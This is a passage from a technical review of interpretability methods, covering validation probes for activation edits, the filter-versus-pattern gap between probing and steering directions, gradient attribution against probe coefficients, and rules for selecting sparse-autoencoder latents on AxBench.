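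Completeness depends only on the probe's reading of the target after the edit. If the probe had read 0.8 before the edit, doing nothing would have given a completeness of 0.80, a selectivity of 1 and a reliability of 0.89, better than the edit in the example. Canby and colleagues largely avoided this problem by always aiming for a value that the sentence didn't have. Steering experiments often start from neutral text, so their results should also include the scores of the unedited activations.

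Davies and Khakzar note that editing a sparse autoencoder's features raises the same two questions of how fully the edit controls the concept and what else it disturbs. When Claude 3 Sonnet talked about the Golden Gate Bridge after such an edit, its responses showed that the feature could affect the output, but they didn't answer either question.

### What validation probes showed in BERT

Canby and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement in BERT, a language model that fills in blanks. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the correct verb is "locks" because the subject is singular. The target concept was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the untargeted concept was the grammatical number of the noun just before the blank ("keys"), which shouldn't affect the verb.

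The group used 40 per cent of the Wikipedia sentences to train validation probes, another 40 per cent to train the probes used for the edits, and 20 per cent for testing.

The two concepts are correlated in natural text. In the test set, the noun before the blank was plural after roughly 14 per cent of singular subjects and 29 per cent of plural ones, counting only sentences that had such a noun. The group therefore discarded sentences from the validation probes' training data until the concepts were independent, while keeping the overall share of each label. The test set had about 31,000 sentences with both nouns singular, 5,000 with only the second plural, 10,000 with only the subject plural, and 4,000 with both plural. Making the concepts independent there would leave about 39,000 of these 50,000 sentences, with the second noun plural 18 per cent of the time after either kind of subject.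 The group left the correlation in the data for the editing probes because researchers often can't remove it in practice, and because the group also wanted to measure its effect on the edits.

They compared six editing methods:

- INLP repeatedly trains linear probes and erases the directions they use. RLACE also erases linear information, but searches for the smallest set of directions that will do.
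- AlterRep takes INLP's probes and pushes the activation to the other side of their decision boundaries.
- FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack change the activation, within a size limit, until a nonlinear probe reads the opposite value.

These are the results at BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
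| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable at every layer. The three nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. One possible reason is that BERT encodes number less linearly in its earlier layers. Stronger edits generally improved completeness but reduced selectivity.

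The validation probes read the edited activation before the rest of the model has processed it, so a high completeness score doesn't mean the output changed. Canby and colleagues also recorded how often BERT preferred the correct verb, which was 98.62 per cent of the time without an edit. With AlterRep, it almost always preferred the wrong verb at most strengths, as it should if it relies on the subject's number. Judged on verb choice alone, the nonlinear methods would have looked as good as AlterRep, because they could lower BERT's accuracy as much. But they did so only at strengths beyond their most reliable settings, where selectivity was much lower.

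Linear validation probes ranked the methods in the same order as nonlinear ones at each layer, but gave AlterRep lower selectivity and the two erasing methods higher completeness. The difference is expected, because those methods edit exactly the kind of information that a linear probe detects. If the selecting and scoring probes are both linear, a nonlinear probe is a useful check on the result.

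### Validation probes on newer models

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. They kept the three-way data split, made the two concepts approximately independent in the validation probes' data, and never trained those probes on edited activations. Their own editing method, HDMI, uses no selecting probe. It follows the gradient that raises the model's logit for the new verb form and lowers the logit for the old one. The table gives completeness, selectivity and reliability, in that order, on the agreement task:

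| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94, 0.81, 0.87 | 0.93, 0.85, 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95, 0.65, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.32, 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58, 0.33, 0.42 | 0.44, 1.00, 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54, 0.41, 0.47 | 0.71, 0.53, 0.61 |

FGSM and PGD had the same reliability on Pythia-70M. FGSM did not disturb the other concept but often failed to change the target, while PGD changed the target more often but disturbed the other concept. A report should therefore give separate scores for changing the target and preserving the other concept, as well as reliability.

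Whether a score is independent depends on how the researcher chose the edit. Verb choice is a useful second score in the BERT experiment, but it would be nearly circular for HDMI, which works by changing the logits of the verbs. The validation probes are a more independent test of HDMI.

Part of HDMI's advantage over the other three methods may come from error in the probes those methods use. On some tasks with Pythia-70M, the accuracy of the probes used for selection fell to about 70 per cent, which made the three methods unstable until Khorasani and colleagues trained those probes on more data.

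A perfect selectivity score can also be uninformative, because a validation probe can reveal damage to a concept only if that concept varies in the probe's data. In one test of reflexive pronouns such as "himself", all four methods scored exactly 1.00 on both models. The untargeted property was the type of the most recent preposition, which probably varied little in those sentences.

### Reading edited activations

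Even a well-trained validation probe has learned only from natural activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering does, because the activations that prompts can produce are isolated points. This holds for edits of any size, including ones too small to affect a probe's reading, so it doesn't show that the reading is wrong, but it does mean that nobody can check the reading against a real sentence with the same activation. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) cautions that a probe trained on finite data may not keep its properties outside that data.

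Probe error may explain the low scores of the erasing methods in BERT. INLP and AlterRep used the same probes, but reliability was 0.46 for INLP and 0.83 for AlterRep. AlterRep's edit corresponds to a real change, from "boy" to "boys", while INLP erases number, and English has no form of "boy" without it. Canby and colleagues suggest that the validation probes were applied to activations with no natural counterpart, which they call "validation probe distribution shift". If so, some of INLP's apparent failure is a scoring error.

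In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues found that common edits move activations away from their natural range. The edits included shifts along a difference in means, SAE reconstructions, and swaps of learned subspaces. They call a shift harmless if the later layers ignore it, for example because their weights multiply it to zero. But a shift that is harmless to the model can still mislead a scoring probe, which has its own weights w. If the later layers ignore an added vector v but w · v is large, the score rises and the output stays the same. Moving the probe to the final layer doesn't entirely solve this, because the residual stream carries v forward even if no layer uses it.

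Three simple measurements show how far an edit has moved an activation. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) reports them for a network that plans routes between 100 points:

| Steering strength | Length after edit ÷ length before | Cosine similarity to original | Length of edit ÷ length of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
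| 10 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

These numbers should be compared with the same measurements on natural sentences. If natural positive and negative sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.999, an edit that leaves a similarity of 0.99 between the original and steered activations has moved the activation much further than a real change of sentiment would. Similarly, if the probe's logits for real sentences range from −8 to 8 and the steered activation scores 40, the probe is extrapolating, and the extra 32 points shouldn't count as extra sentiment.

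Training the scoring probe on edited activations doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows their correct labels. If a researcher labelled them "positive" because the edit was supposed to make them positive, the probe could learn to recognise the edit itself. It would then score the edit as successful even when the text hadn't changed.

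## Why an accurate probe can select the wrong feature

A probe can read a concept perfectly and still identify the wrong part of the activation to edit. An accurate probe often has to use parts of the activation that don't vary with the concept, because those parts help cancel noise. The model may also not use the information the probe finds.

### The reading direction and the varying direction

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, illustrate the first problem with an activation that has only two entries:

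x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

Suppose the signal is sentiment and the noise is formality, which varies independently. A high x₁ may mean that the text is positive or that it is formal. Subtracting x₂ removes the formality and leaves only the sentiment, so the best linear probe has weights (1, −1). But if sentiment rises by 1 and formality stays the same, the activation changes by (1, 0).

The weights (1, −1) are the reading direction, or filter, and (1, 0) is the varying direction, or pattern. These terms come from neuroimaging. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a brain function originates in order to decide where to remove tissue. Someone who steers a model is in a similar position.

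In the example, sentiment is x₁ − x₂ and formality is x₂, so the effect of any edit is easy to calculate:

| Edit | Change in sentiment | Change in formality |
|---|---|---|
| Add (1, 0), the pattern | +1 | 0 |
| Add (1, −1), the filter | +2 | −1 |
| Add (0, −1), the second entry alone | +1 | −1 |

Steering along the pattern changes only sentiment, while steering along the filter also makes the text less formal. A researcher who measured only sentiment would prefer the filter, because it changes sentiment about 1.4 times as much even when the two edits have the same length.

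The same problem affects the choice of a single neuron. Ranking neurons by the size of their probe weights would tie x₁ and x₂, although x₂ alone contains no information about sentiment. Ranking them by correlation with the label would correctly put x₁ first, but might make x₁ look like a weak choice. If formality has three times the standard deviation of sentiment, the correlation between x₁ and sentiment is only 0.32.

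One can recover the pattern from the filter by multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how the entries vary together. If sentiment has a variance of 1 and formality a variance of 9, this gives

(10 × 1 + 9 × (−1), 9 × 1 + 9 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Navigating Neural Space* that, for a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the difference in means. They tested this on image classifiers by adding artificial concepts, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. They found the true direction by comparing the activations for the same image with and without the timestamp. The difference in means was closer to the true direction than the weights of a linear classifier at all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on all three datasets. The classifier weights separated the two classes better.

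The difference in means also includes anything that happens to accompany the concept in the data. If the positive texts are also more formal by 0.5 on average, the difference in means is (1.5, 0.5), and adding it makes the output more formal as well as more positive. The filter (1, −1) still reads sentiment perfectly.

### Comparing the two directions in language models

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call this mismatch the "predict/control discrepancy". They suggest it is especially likely when a model has several features for one concept. For example, a researcher might train a toxicity probe only on the last token of each prompt, which is often a harmless function word. The resulting direction could predict toxic output well but be the wrong one for controlling it.

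To measure the discrepancy, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a series of directions that runs from a filter to the difference in means, Δμ:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Σ_W is the covariance of the activations within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the formula corrects for that covariance. In the two-entry example, where formality has variance v, the formula gives the direction (1, −v/(v + λ)). A very small λ gives the filter (1, −1), a very large λ gives the pattern (1, 0), and λ = v gives (1, −0.5).

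They tested 13 values of λ, along with the difference in means, Δμ, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For a fair comparison, they scaled every edit to change the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the directions with λ close to the average within-class variance made the best probes, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. The best steering directions had a λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance, and so lay much closer to the difference in means.

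How much steering effect was lost by using a probe's direction depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, it worked about as well (99 to 111 per cent). An intermediate direction did 27 to 56 per cent better than the difference in means for sentiment, but when the texts used for probing and steering were matched, this gain disappeared in two of the models and shrank in the third. So a probe's direction sometimes works well for steering, but the probe's accuracy doesn't indicate when.

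Using the difference in means doesn't guarantee success either. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied such vectors in the outputs of individual attention heads. Some of them separated texts with and without a concept very well, yet adding them made the model express the concept less, and subtracting them had the opposite effect. They found these inverted vectors in three models, across five concepts including corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction). They developed a test that identifies inverted vectors from their effect on later heads, without generating any text. Reversing the sign of the vectors it flagged improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138 per cent.

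Knowing how natural activations vary with a concept isn't enough to predict how later layers will respond to an edit. Researchers have to measure or calculate that response separately.

### Probe-implied change and intervention attribution

Guo and colleagues compare two ways of predicting the effect of an edit on an output F, which in their experiments is the log-probability of the correct answer. (They standardise it within each task, so that different tasks are comparable.)

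One prediction comes from a linear probe. For each latent, they calculate a score, which is the dot product of the latent's decoder direction and the activation at the final token. They then fit a straight line that predicts F from the score. The slope of the line is the probe coefficient:

β = cov(score, F) / var(score)

The probe-implied change, ρ, is β times the average change in the score that the edit causes. If an edit raises the score by 1, ρ equals β. This probe predicts the model's output, whereas the sentiment and truthfulness probes predict a label. The two approaches are still closely related, because for a given score and target, rescaling a correlation gives β, as does rescaling a difference in means when the target is binary.

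The other prediction comes from the model's gradient, ∇F, which lists how fast the output changes as each entry of the activation increases. The intervention attribution is the average over prompts of the edit Δ multiplied by the gradient:

α = average of Δ · ∇F

If an edit adds 0.5 to an entry whose gradient is 0.2, the predicted change is 0.1. This first-order prediction assumes the gradient stays the same throughout the edit. One backward pass per prompt produces the whole gradient, and its dot product with a latent's decoder direction predicts the effect of steering with that latent.

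### Why natural activations are not enough

Suppose the two entries of an activation, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every natural prompt. The activations might be (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 5), with outputs of 1, 2 and 5. The model could be computing x₁, x₂ or 5x₁ − 4x₂, since all three formulas fit the data exactly. Adding 1 to x₁ alone changes the output by 1 under the first formula, 0 under the second and 5 under the third. This edit moves an activation such as (2, 2) to (3, 2), which is off the line containing all the natural activations, and the data contain no information about the outputs there.

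Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the average edit points even partly outside the space spanned by differences between natural activations, the natural data are compatible with any first-order effect, positive or negative. No correlation, rank test, difference in means or probe can determine the effect, because each uses only the natural activations and outputs. A researcher needs either prompts in which the entries vary separately or access to the model's computation, such as its gradients.

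The limit certainly applied to the prompts in their study. They compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length. No group had more than 11 prompts, so the differences within a group spanned at most 10 dimensions, while the activations have between 768 and 4,096 at each token. For the median latent, the part of the steering edit outside the observed space was more than 99.9 per cent as long as the whole edit. A larger collection of text would span more dimensions, but the proof doesn't establish how many.

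### Three reasons for the gap

Once gradients are available, it is possible to work out exactly why the probe and the attribution disagree. Let u be the average edit and g the average gradient. Let v be the pattern that goes with the edit, meaning the average difference between natural activations whose scores differ by as much as the edit changes the score. Then

ρ = v · g + s

α = u · g + e

and subtracting gives

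ρ − α = s + (v − u) · g − e

The Stein residual, s, is the error from fitting a straight line to a curved response. If the output were a linear function of the activation, the probe's slope would be exactly v · g and s would be zero. It would also be zero if the activations followed a Gaussian distribution, but activations from a few prompts don't.

The omitted-variable term, (v − u) · g, arises because a probe can't separate its score from everything that varies with it. In natural text, when the score rises, other parts of the activation also change, including parts at other tokens. The effect attributed to the score therefore includes theirs, but the edit doesn't change those parts.

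The edit-gradient covariance, e, matters when both the edit and the model's sensitivity differ from prompt to prompt. Switching off a latent (ablation) changes the activation a lot on prompts where the latent is very active and not at all where it is inactive. If the model is also more sensitive on the prompts where the latent is active, multiplying the average edit by the average gradient gives the wrong average effect. The covariance is zero for ordinary steering, which makes the same edit to every prompt.

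In the clearest example, H = (X, X) has two equal entries, and the output, F = x₂, depends only on the second. A probe on the first entry fits perfectly because x₁ always equals x₂. Its slope is 1, so it predicts that adding 1 to x₁ will raise the output by 1, but changing x₁ alone has no effect on the output.

In this case the pattern is v = (1, 1), since both entries rise together in natural activations, while the edit is u = (1, 0). The gradient is g = (0, 1), because the output depends only on x₂. So

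ρ = v · g = 1

α = u · g = 0

(v − u) · g = (0, 1) · (0, 1) = 1

The omitted-variable term accounts for the whole gap. This would happen if two latents always fired together on positive sentences but the model used only one of them. The unused latent resembles what Arad and colleagues call an input feature, since it responds to the concept without promoting it in the output. Choosing it would clearly be probe error, because the basis contains another latent that works. More sentences would help only if the two latents differed on some of them.

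The next table includes this example and two others from Guo and colleagues, one for each remaining term. The fifth column gives the average effect of the whole edit, which is easy to compute for functions this simple.

| Activation | Output | Edit | Probe predicts (ρ) | Actual effect | Gradient predicts (α) | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Stein residual |
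| (X, X) | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | Omitted variable |
| 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Edit-gradient covariance |

In the last row, the probe's prediction is correct, while the gradient's is off by a factor of 2. The output is curved and the edit is large, so the gradient at the starting point is a poor approximation over the whole path. The identity accounts exactly for the difference between the two predictions, but it doesn't guarantee that the gradient predicts the effect of a large edit better than the probe does.

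### The size of the gap in four models

Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one autoencoder at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, giving the last letter of a word, completing a sentence with the right person's name, and simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to measure gradients and effects.

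They grouped the prompts by answer and length because a probe fitted to all the prompts of a task together mostly detects which answer is correct or how long the prompt is. When they fitted probes this way, differences between the groups accounted for a median of 63 to 82 per cent of the coefficient.

For the latents that the statistical test selected, the median ratio of attribution to probe coefficient ranged from 2.8 to 4.6 per cent across the models, so the coefficient was typically 22 to 36 times too large as a prediction of the first-order effect of steering. In the median, the Stein residual was 58 to 92 per cent as large as the coefficient, and the omitted-variable term was 41 to 59 per cent as large.

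Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the low ratios, even though the groups of prompts were small. The researchers simulated the ratios under the assumption that each coefficient equalled the attribution apart from sampling noise. The simulated median ratio was between 7 and 23 per cent, and in every model all 20,000 simulated medians were higher than the observed one. The evidence about direction is weaker. The coefficient and the attribution had opposite signs for 22 to 36 per cent of the selected latents, but noise alone would have produced more disagreement. Among the 141 cases in which both were clearly different from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

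The group also selected the ten latents with the largest coefficients for each task and steered with them by a small amount. The coefficients were about 130 to 400 times the measured effects in the median. The attribution was closer to the measured effect than the coefficient was in all 380 cases, and predicted it almost perfectly. These were very gentle edits, however, which typically changed the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of a per cent. A gradient ought to be accurate at that scale, so the result mainly confirms that the calculation is correct and shows how far off the probe is. (The gap also appeared with a second autoencoder in the three models for which a suitable one was available.)

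### Ablations and silent latents

Ablation is a harder test because it removes a latent's whole activation at every token except the first. Guo and colleagues ablated one latent at a time and checked whether each method had predicted the correct direction of the change:

| Model | Gradient: correct sign | Probe: correct sign | Latents with a non-negligible attribution but a near-zero probe prediction |
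|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 4% |

Comparing the probe with a coin toss misleadingly makes it look worse than chance, because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a disagreement. The probe reads only the final token, so it predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive there. Many latents fire earlier in the prompt and never at the end. In "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for example, a latent that responds to country names might fire at "Turkey" but not at "speak". Ablating it could change the answer considerably, but the probe would still predict no effect. Of the 217 latents in the last column, 213 never fired at the final token in the prompts used for the comparison.

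The group's counts for whole latents, averaged over prompts, give some idea of how often the probe gets the direction wrong when it predicts a change. Where neither the attribution nor the probe-implied change was negligible, the two had the same sign about two-thirds of the time. When the signs matched, the probe still usually overstated the effect, by a median factor of 7.5 to 11 depending on the model.

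Making the probe read every token fixes only part of the problem. When the group averaged the scores over all the prompt's tokens, the share of latents for which the probe missed the edit entirely fell from 9–53 per cent to at most 2 per cent. But the averaged probes still predicted effects several times too large, and their predictions had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16–54 per cent of cases. The remaining error comes from the curvature and the correlated features, which affect the probe whichever tokens it reads.

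Gradients predicted the direction of an ablation's effect better than its size. Within a task, the correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only 0.60 and 0.57 in the two Gemma models. The prediction also depends on taking the gradient and the latent's activation from the same prompt. For 17 to 52 per cent of latents, the edit-gradient covariance was larger than the product of the average edit and average gradient, and in 4 to 26 per cent of cases including it reversed the sign of the prediction. Averaging the gradients first to save time may therefore select the wrong latent.

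### Where gradients stop working

Steering experiments often use much larger edits than these, so Guo and colleagues repeated the steering with edits of one, two and five times each latent's maximum activation. They counted the gradient as having failed if the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size.

At 1× the maximum, this happened for 4 to 24 per cent of the latents their statistical test had selected, and at 5× the maximum, for 65 to 74 per cent. The attribution was still closer to the measured effect than the probe coefficient was in at least 95 per cent of cases, but the coefficient was so far off that this is weak evidence that the attribution was accurate.

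Mueller and colleagues also used a strength of five times the maximum in the sentiment experiment, but they set the latent to that value, whereas Guo and colleagues added that amount. Guo and colleagues also averaged the response per unit of steering forwards and backwards, so the effect of steering in only one direction may differ. Still, anyone who selects latents by gradient and then steers at this strength should measure the effect directly.

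The same limit shows up when the goal is to find the best latent. The group took 28 combinations of model and task and asked how often each rule ranked first the latent with the largest measured response:

| Rule | Edit of one standard deviation | One times the maximum | Five times the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| Statistical test | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Probe coefficient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
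| Random choice (expected) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

For small edits, the attribution always found the strongest latent, while the other rules did about as well as chance. At five times the maximum, the attribution did only slightly better than chance.

In a final comparison, each rule chose a set of up to ten latents per task, and the group ablated each set on prompts not used to measure the gradients. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than those chosen by difference in means in 24 combinations and by the group's own statistical test in 23. The average advantage over the statistical test was not clearly different from zero once the analysis allowed for variation between tasks. Attribution had a built-in advantage on this measure because it chose sets to maximise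 the predicted effect on the answer's log-probability.

Selecting latents by their effect on the answer can also pick ones that change more than the target concept. A latent might have a large effect because it disrupts the whole sentence, and the researcher would miss this unless they also calculated attribution for the other concepts. Guo and colleagues knew the correct answer to each prompt, so they could use its log-probability as the output for attribution. Sentiment has no single correct answer, and a researcher who used the scoring probe's logit instead would again be selecting and scoring with the same probe.

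## Changing the selection rule while the autoencoder stays fixed

To test whether steering failed because of a bad choice of latent, a researcher can change only the rule that picks latents and keep the autoencoder, layer, strength search and score fixed. If the new rule picks a latent that moves the same concept, the earlier failure was probe error. Two rules may pick almost entirely different latents from the same autoencoder. In Guo and colleagues' work, their statistical test also selected, on average, no more than 3 per cent of the latents with the largest probe coefficients for each task.

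AxBench is the best-known case in which a change of rule seemed to overturn a verdict against the features.

### How AxBench paired latents with concepts

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from descriptions of autoencoder latents. The website Neuronpedia publishes a short description of each latent in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Language models wrote these descriptions, typically from examples of text that activated the latent. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions per layer, used each as a concept, and steered towards it with the latent it described. For each concept, the model answered ten instructions at 14 steering strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to compute the score.

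These are some of the results for Gemma-2-9B, on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent, chosen by description | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent, chosen by detection | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.108 | 0.099 |

ReFT-r1 trains a single direction per concept, both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it. Its scores suggest that one direction per concept can do far better than the latents did.

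The table already includes one change of selection rule. For the row "chosen by detection", Wu and colleagues searched the whole autoencoder for the latent that best separated labelled text with the concept from text without it. Averaged across the four layers they tested, the detection AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score went from 0.165 to 0.157. This is evidence against selecting latents by detection, but it doesn't show that better selection can't help or that the dictionary is at fault. Both rules depend on when a latent fires, and neither measures its effect on the output, so the autoencoder may contain better latents that neither rule selected. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the automatic descriptions, which often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

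### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues proposed selecting features by their effect on the model's output. They distinguished input features, which mainly respond to certain tokens, from output features, which make the model write certain tokens.

Both of their scores start from a list of 20 tokens for each latent. To get the list, they used a technique called the logit lens. They treated the latent's decoder direction as a final activation, passed it through the model's last normalisation and output matrix, and took the tokens with the highest logits. For the hair latent described earlier, the list begins with variants of "hair".

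The input score is the share of a latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on the list, measured over up to 100 sentences in which the latent fired strongly. The latent for "primary" scored 0.82 and the hair latent 0.

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steered with the latent at a strength of 10. They then found the listed token that the model ranked highest as the next word. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

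P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

The correction for rank has little effect. A token with a probability of at least 0.001 must be among the top 1,000, and in a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens the correction then lowers p by at most 0.4 per cent. On a neutral prompt, the second term is usually close to zero, so the output score is roughly the probability that the steered model's next token is the most likely one on the list. The hair latent scored 0.81 and the "primary" latent 0.000005.

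This formula doesn't include the concept a researcher wants to steer towards, so a latent can have a high output score and still promote words that don't match its description. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, studied 215 latents in Gemma-2-2B for which they had good evidence of both the triggering text and the promoted words. The two had the same meaning for only 29 per cent of the latents. For another 64 per cent, the meanings were different but related, as with a latent that fired on tourism and promoted "Malibu" and "Kauai". One of the remaining latents fired on the word "progress" and promoted British English forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", so using it to steer towards progress would fail, however strongly it affected the output.

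Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B (2,600 latents) and Gemma-2-9B (4,200 latents). In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored highly on both.

They then steered with each latent on 50 neutral openings and counted how many listed tokens appeared in the next 20 tokens. Each text contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens across all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 for latents with an output score of at least 0.9. Randomly selecting the same number of latents produced no significant gain. Depth accounts for part of the increase, since latents from the later layers averaged about 0.8 without any filter. The measure is also nearly circular, because it counts the same tokens whose probability determines the output score. AxBench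 is a more independent test, because it uses a language model to judge whole responses against the concept's description.

### How much of the gain came from filtering

On AxBench, Arad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B with the benchmark's own pairs of concepts and latents. They then averaged the scores over only those latents whose output score passed a threshold:

| Latents included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
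|---|---|---|
| All, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

From top to bottom, the score roughly triples at both layers. However, 29 per cent of the increase at layer 20 and 75 per cent of the increase at layer 31 came before any filtering. The filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. A stricter threshold didn't always help at layer 20, where the score fell when the threshold rose from 0.001 to 0.01.

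Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores may be higher because they sampled different instructions or because a language model is an unstable judge. They also used a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o-mini), a different edit and a different rule for choosing the strength.

The order of averaging may matter too. Wu and colleagues computed the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each response. Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over five responses and then took the harmonic mean, which never lowers the result and can raise it a lot. Suppose one response gets 2 for concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Each has a harmonic mean of 0, but their averaged ratings are 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2, even though neither response both included the concept and followed the instruction.

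These differences make it risky to compare the new SAE scores with the old scores for other methods, as Arad and colleagues did. At layer 31, the filtered latents scored 0.470 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.401. But the new procedure raised the latents' score from 0.140 to 0.387 without filtering, and it might also raise ReFT-r1's score.

### Dropping latents also drops concepts

In AxBench, each concept comes with one latent, so filtering out a latent also removes its concept from the average. The filter doesn't find a better latent for any concept or change any response.

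The averages limit how many concepts can have passed the filter. No concept can score below 0, so the share retained times the filtered average can't exceed the unfiltered average. If both averages use the same responses, at most 0.293 / 0.546, or 54 per cent, of the concepts remained at layer 20 under the strictest threshold, and at most 82 per cent at layer 31. Filtering raised the score, so the dropped concepts can't have been counted as zeros.

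The filter is still useful because researchers can use it to screen out a latent before the model generates any long text. But it doesn't show why steering failed for the dropped concepts, since another latent might work for them, or none might.

The retained concepts may also be easier for every method. When Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with tags from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, such as "baseball", scores rose for both prompting and latents. They suggest that the model interpreted the simpler labels better. A fair comparison would therefore rescore prompting and ReFT-r1 on the retained concepts only.

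A cleaner test of selection error would keep all 500 concepts. For each concept, the researcher could shortlist 20 latents, measure how much each latent raises the probability of related words, steer with the best one, and include the failures in the average. An increase in that average would then mean that the new rule had found better latents for some concepts.

### Comparing selection rules on equal terms

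Liu, Li and colleagues removed the differences in procedure by applying several filters to the same AxBench responses, with the same judge. They used 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, where the average score without filtering was 0.140. For each filter, they plotted the average score against the share of concepts retained and measured the area under the curve. Their own filter used a language model to evaluate evidence about both the input and output sides of each latent. Its area was 23.2 per cent larger than with no filter and 30.5 per cent larger than with the output score. These figures imply that the output score's area was about 6 per cent smaller than with no filter.

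Liu, Li and colleagues found that high output scores correlated less reliably with fluent, relevant text in this model. They didn't repeat the test on Gemma-2-9B, so the original gain may be real for the larger model. They also compared the two rules for choosing the strength. One gave 0.140, and the one Arad and colleagues used gave 0.105. If Arad and colleagues' rule also gives lower scores in the larger model, it can't be why the unfiltered scores there were higher.

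Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose another output-based rule in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They amplified one latent at a time and measured the change in the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens, whatever those tokens were. Across 90 autoencoders for three models, latents with large changes had steering scores 52.52 per cent higher on average than those chosen by output score. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because they tried several groups of latents for each autoencoder and kept the group that steered best.

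Selection by detection may also work better than the original AxBench result suggests. Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to tags by how well the latents detected those tags, and required a minimum output score. Removing that requirement made only a modest difference. The selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions, so the new labels weren't the only reason for the improvement.

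This seems to conflict with what Wu and colleagues found when they chose latents by detection. The difference in concepts may explain the discrepancy. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches in each forum, and close matches may steer better than loose ones.

### Split concepts and neighbouring latents

Any rule that scores latents one by one can miss a concept that an autoencoder has spread over several of them, which is known as feature splitting. Suppose that half of the sentences are positive, and that a latent fires at a constant level on a share p of the positive sentences and on no others. Its correlation with the label is

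√(p / (2 − p))

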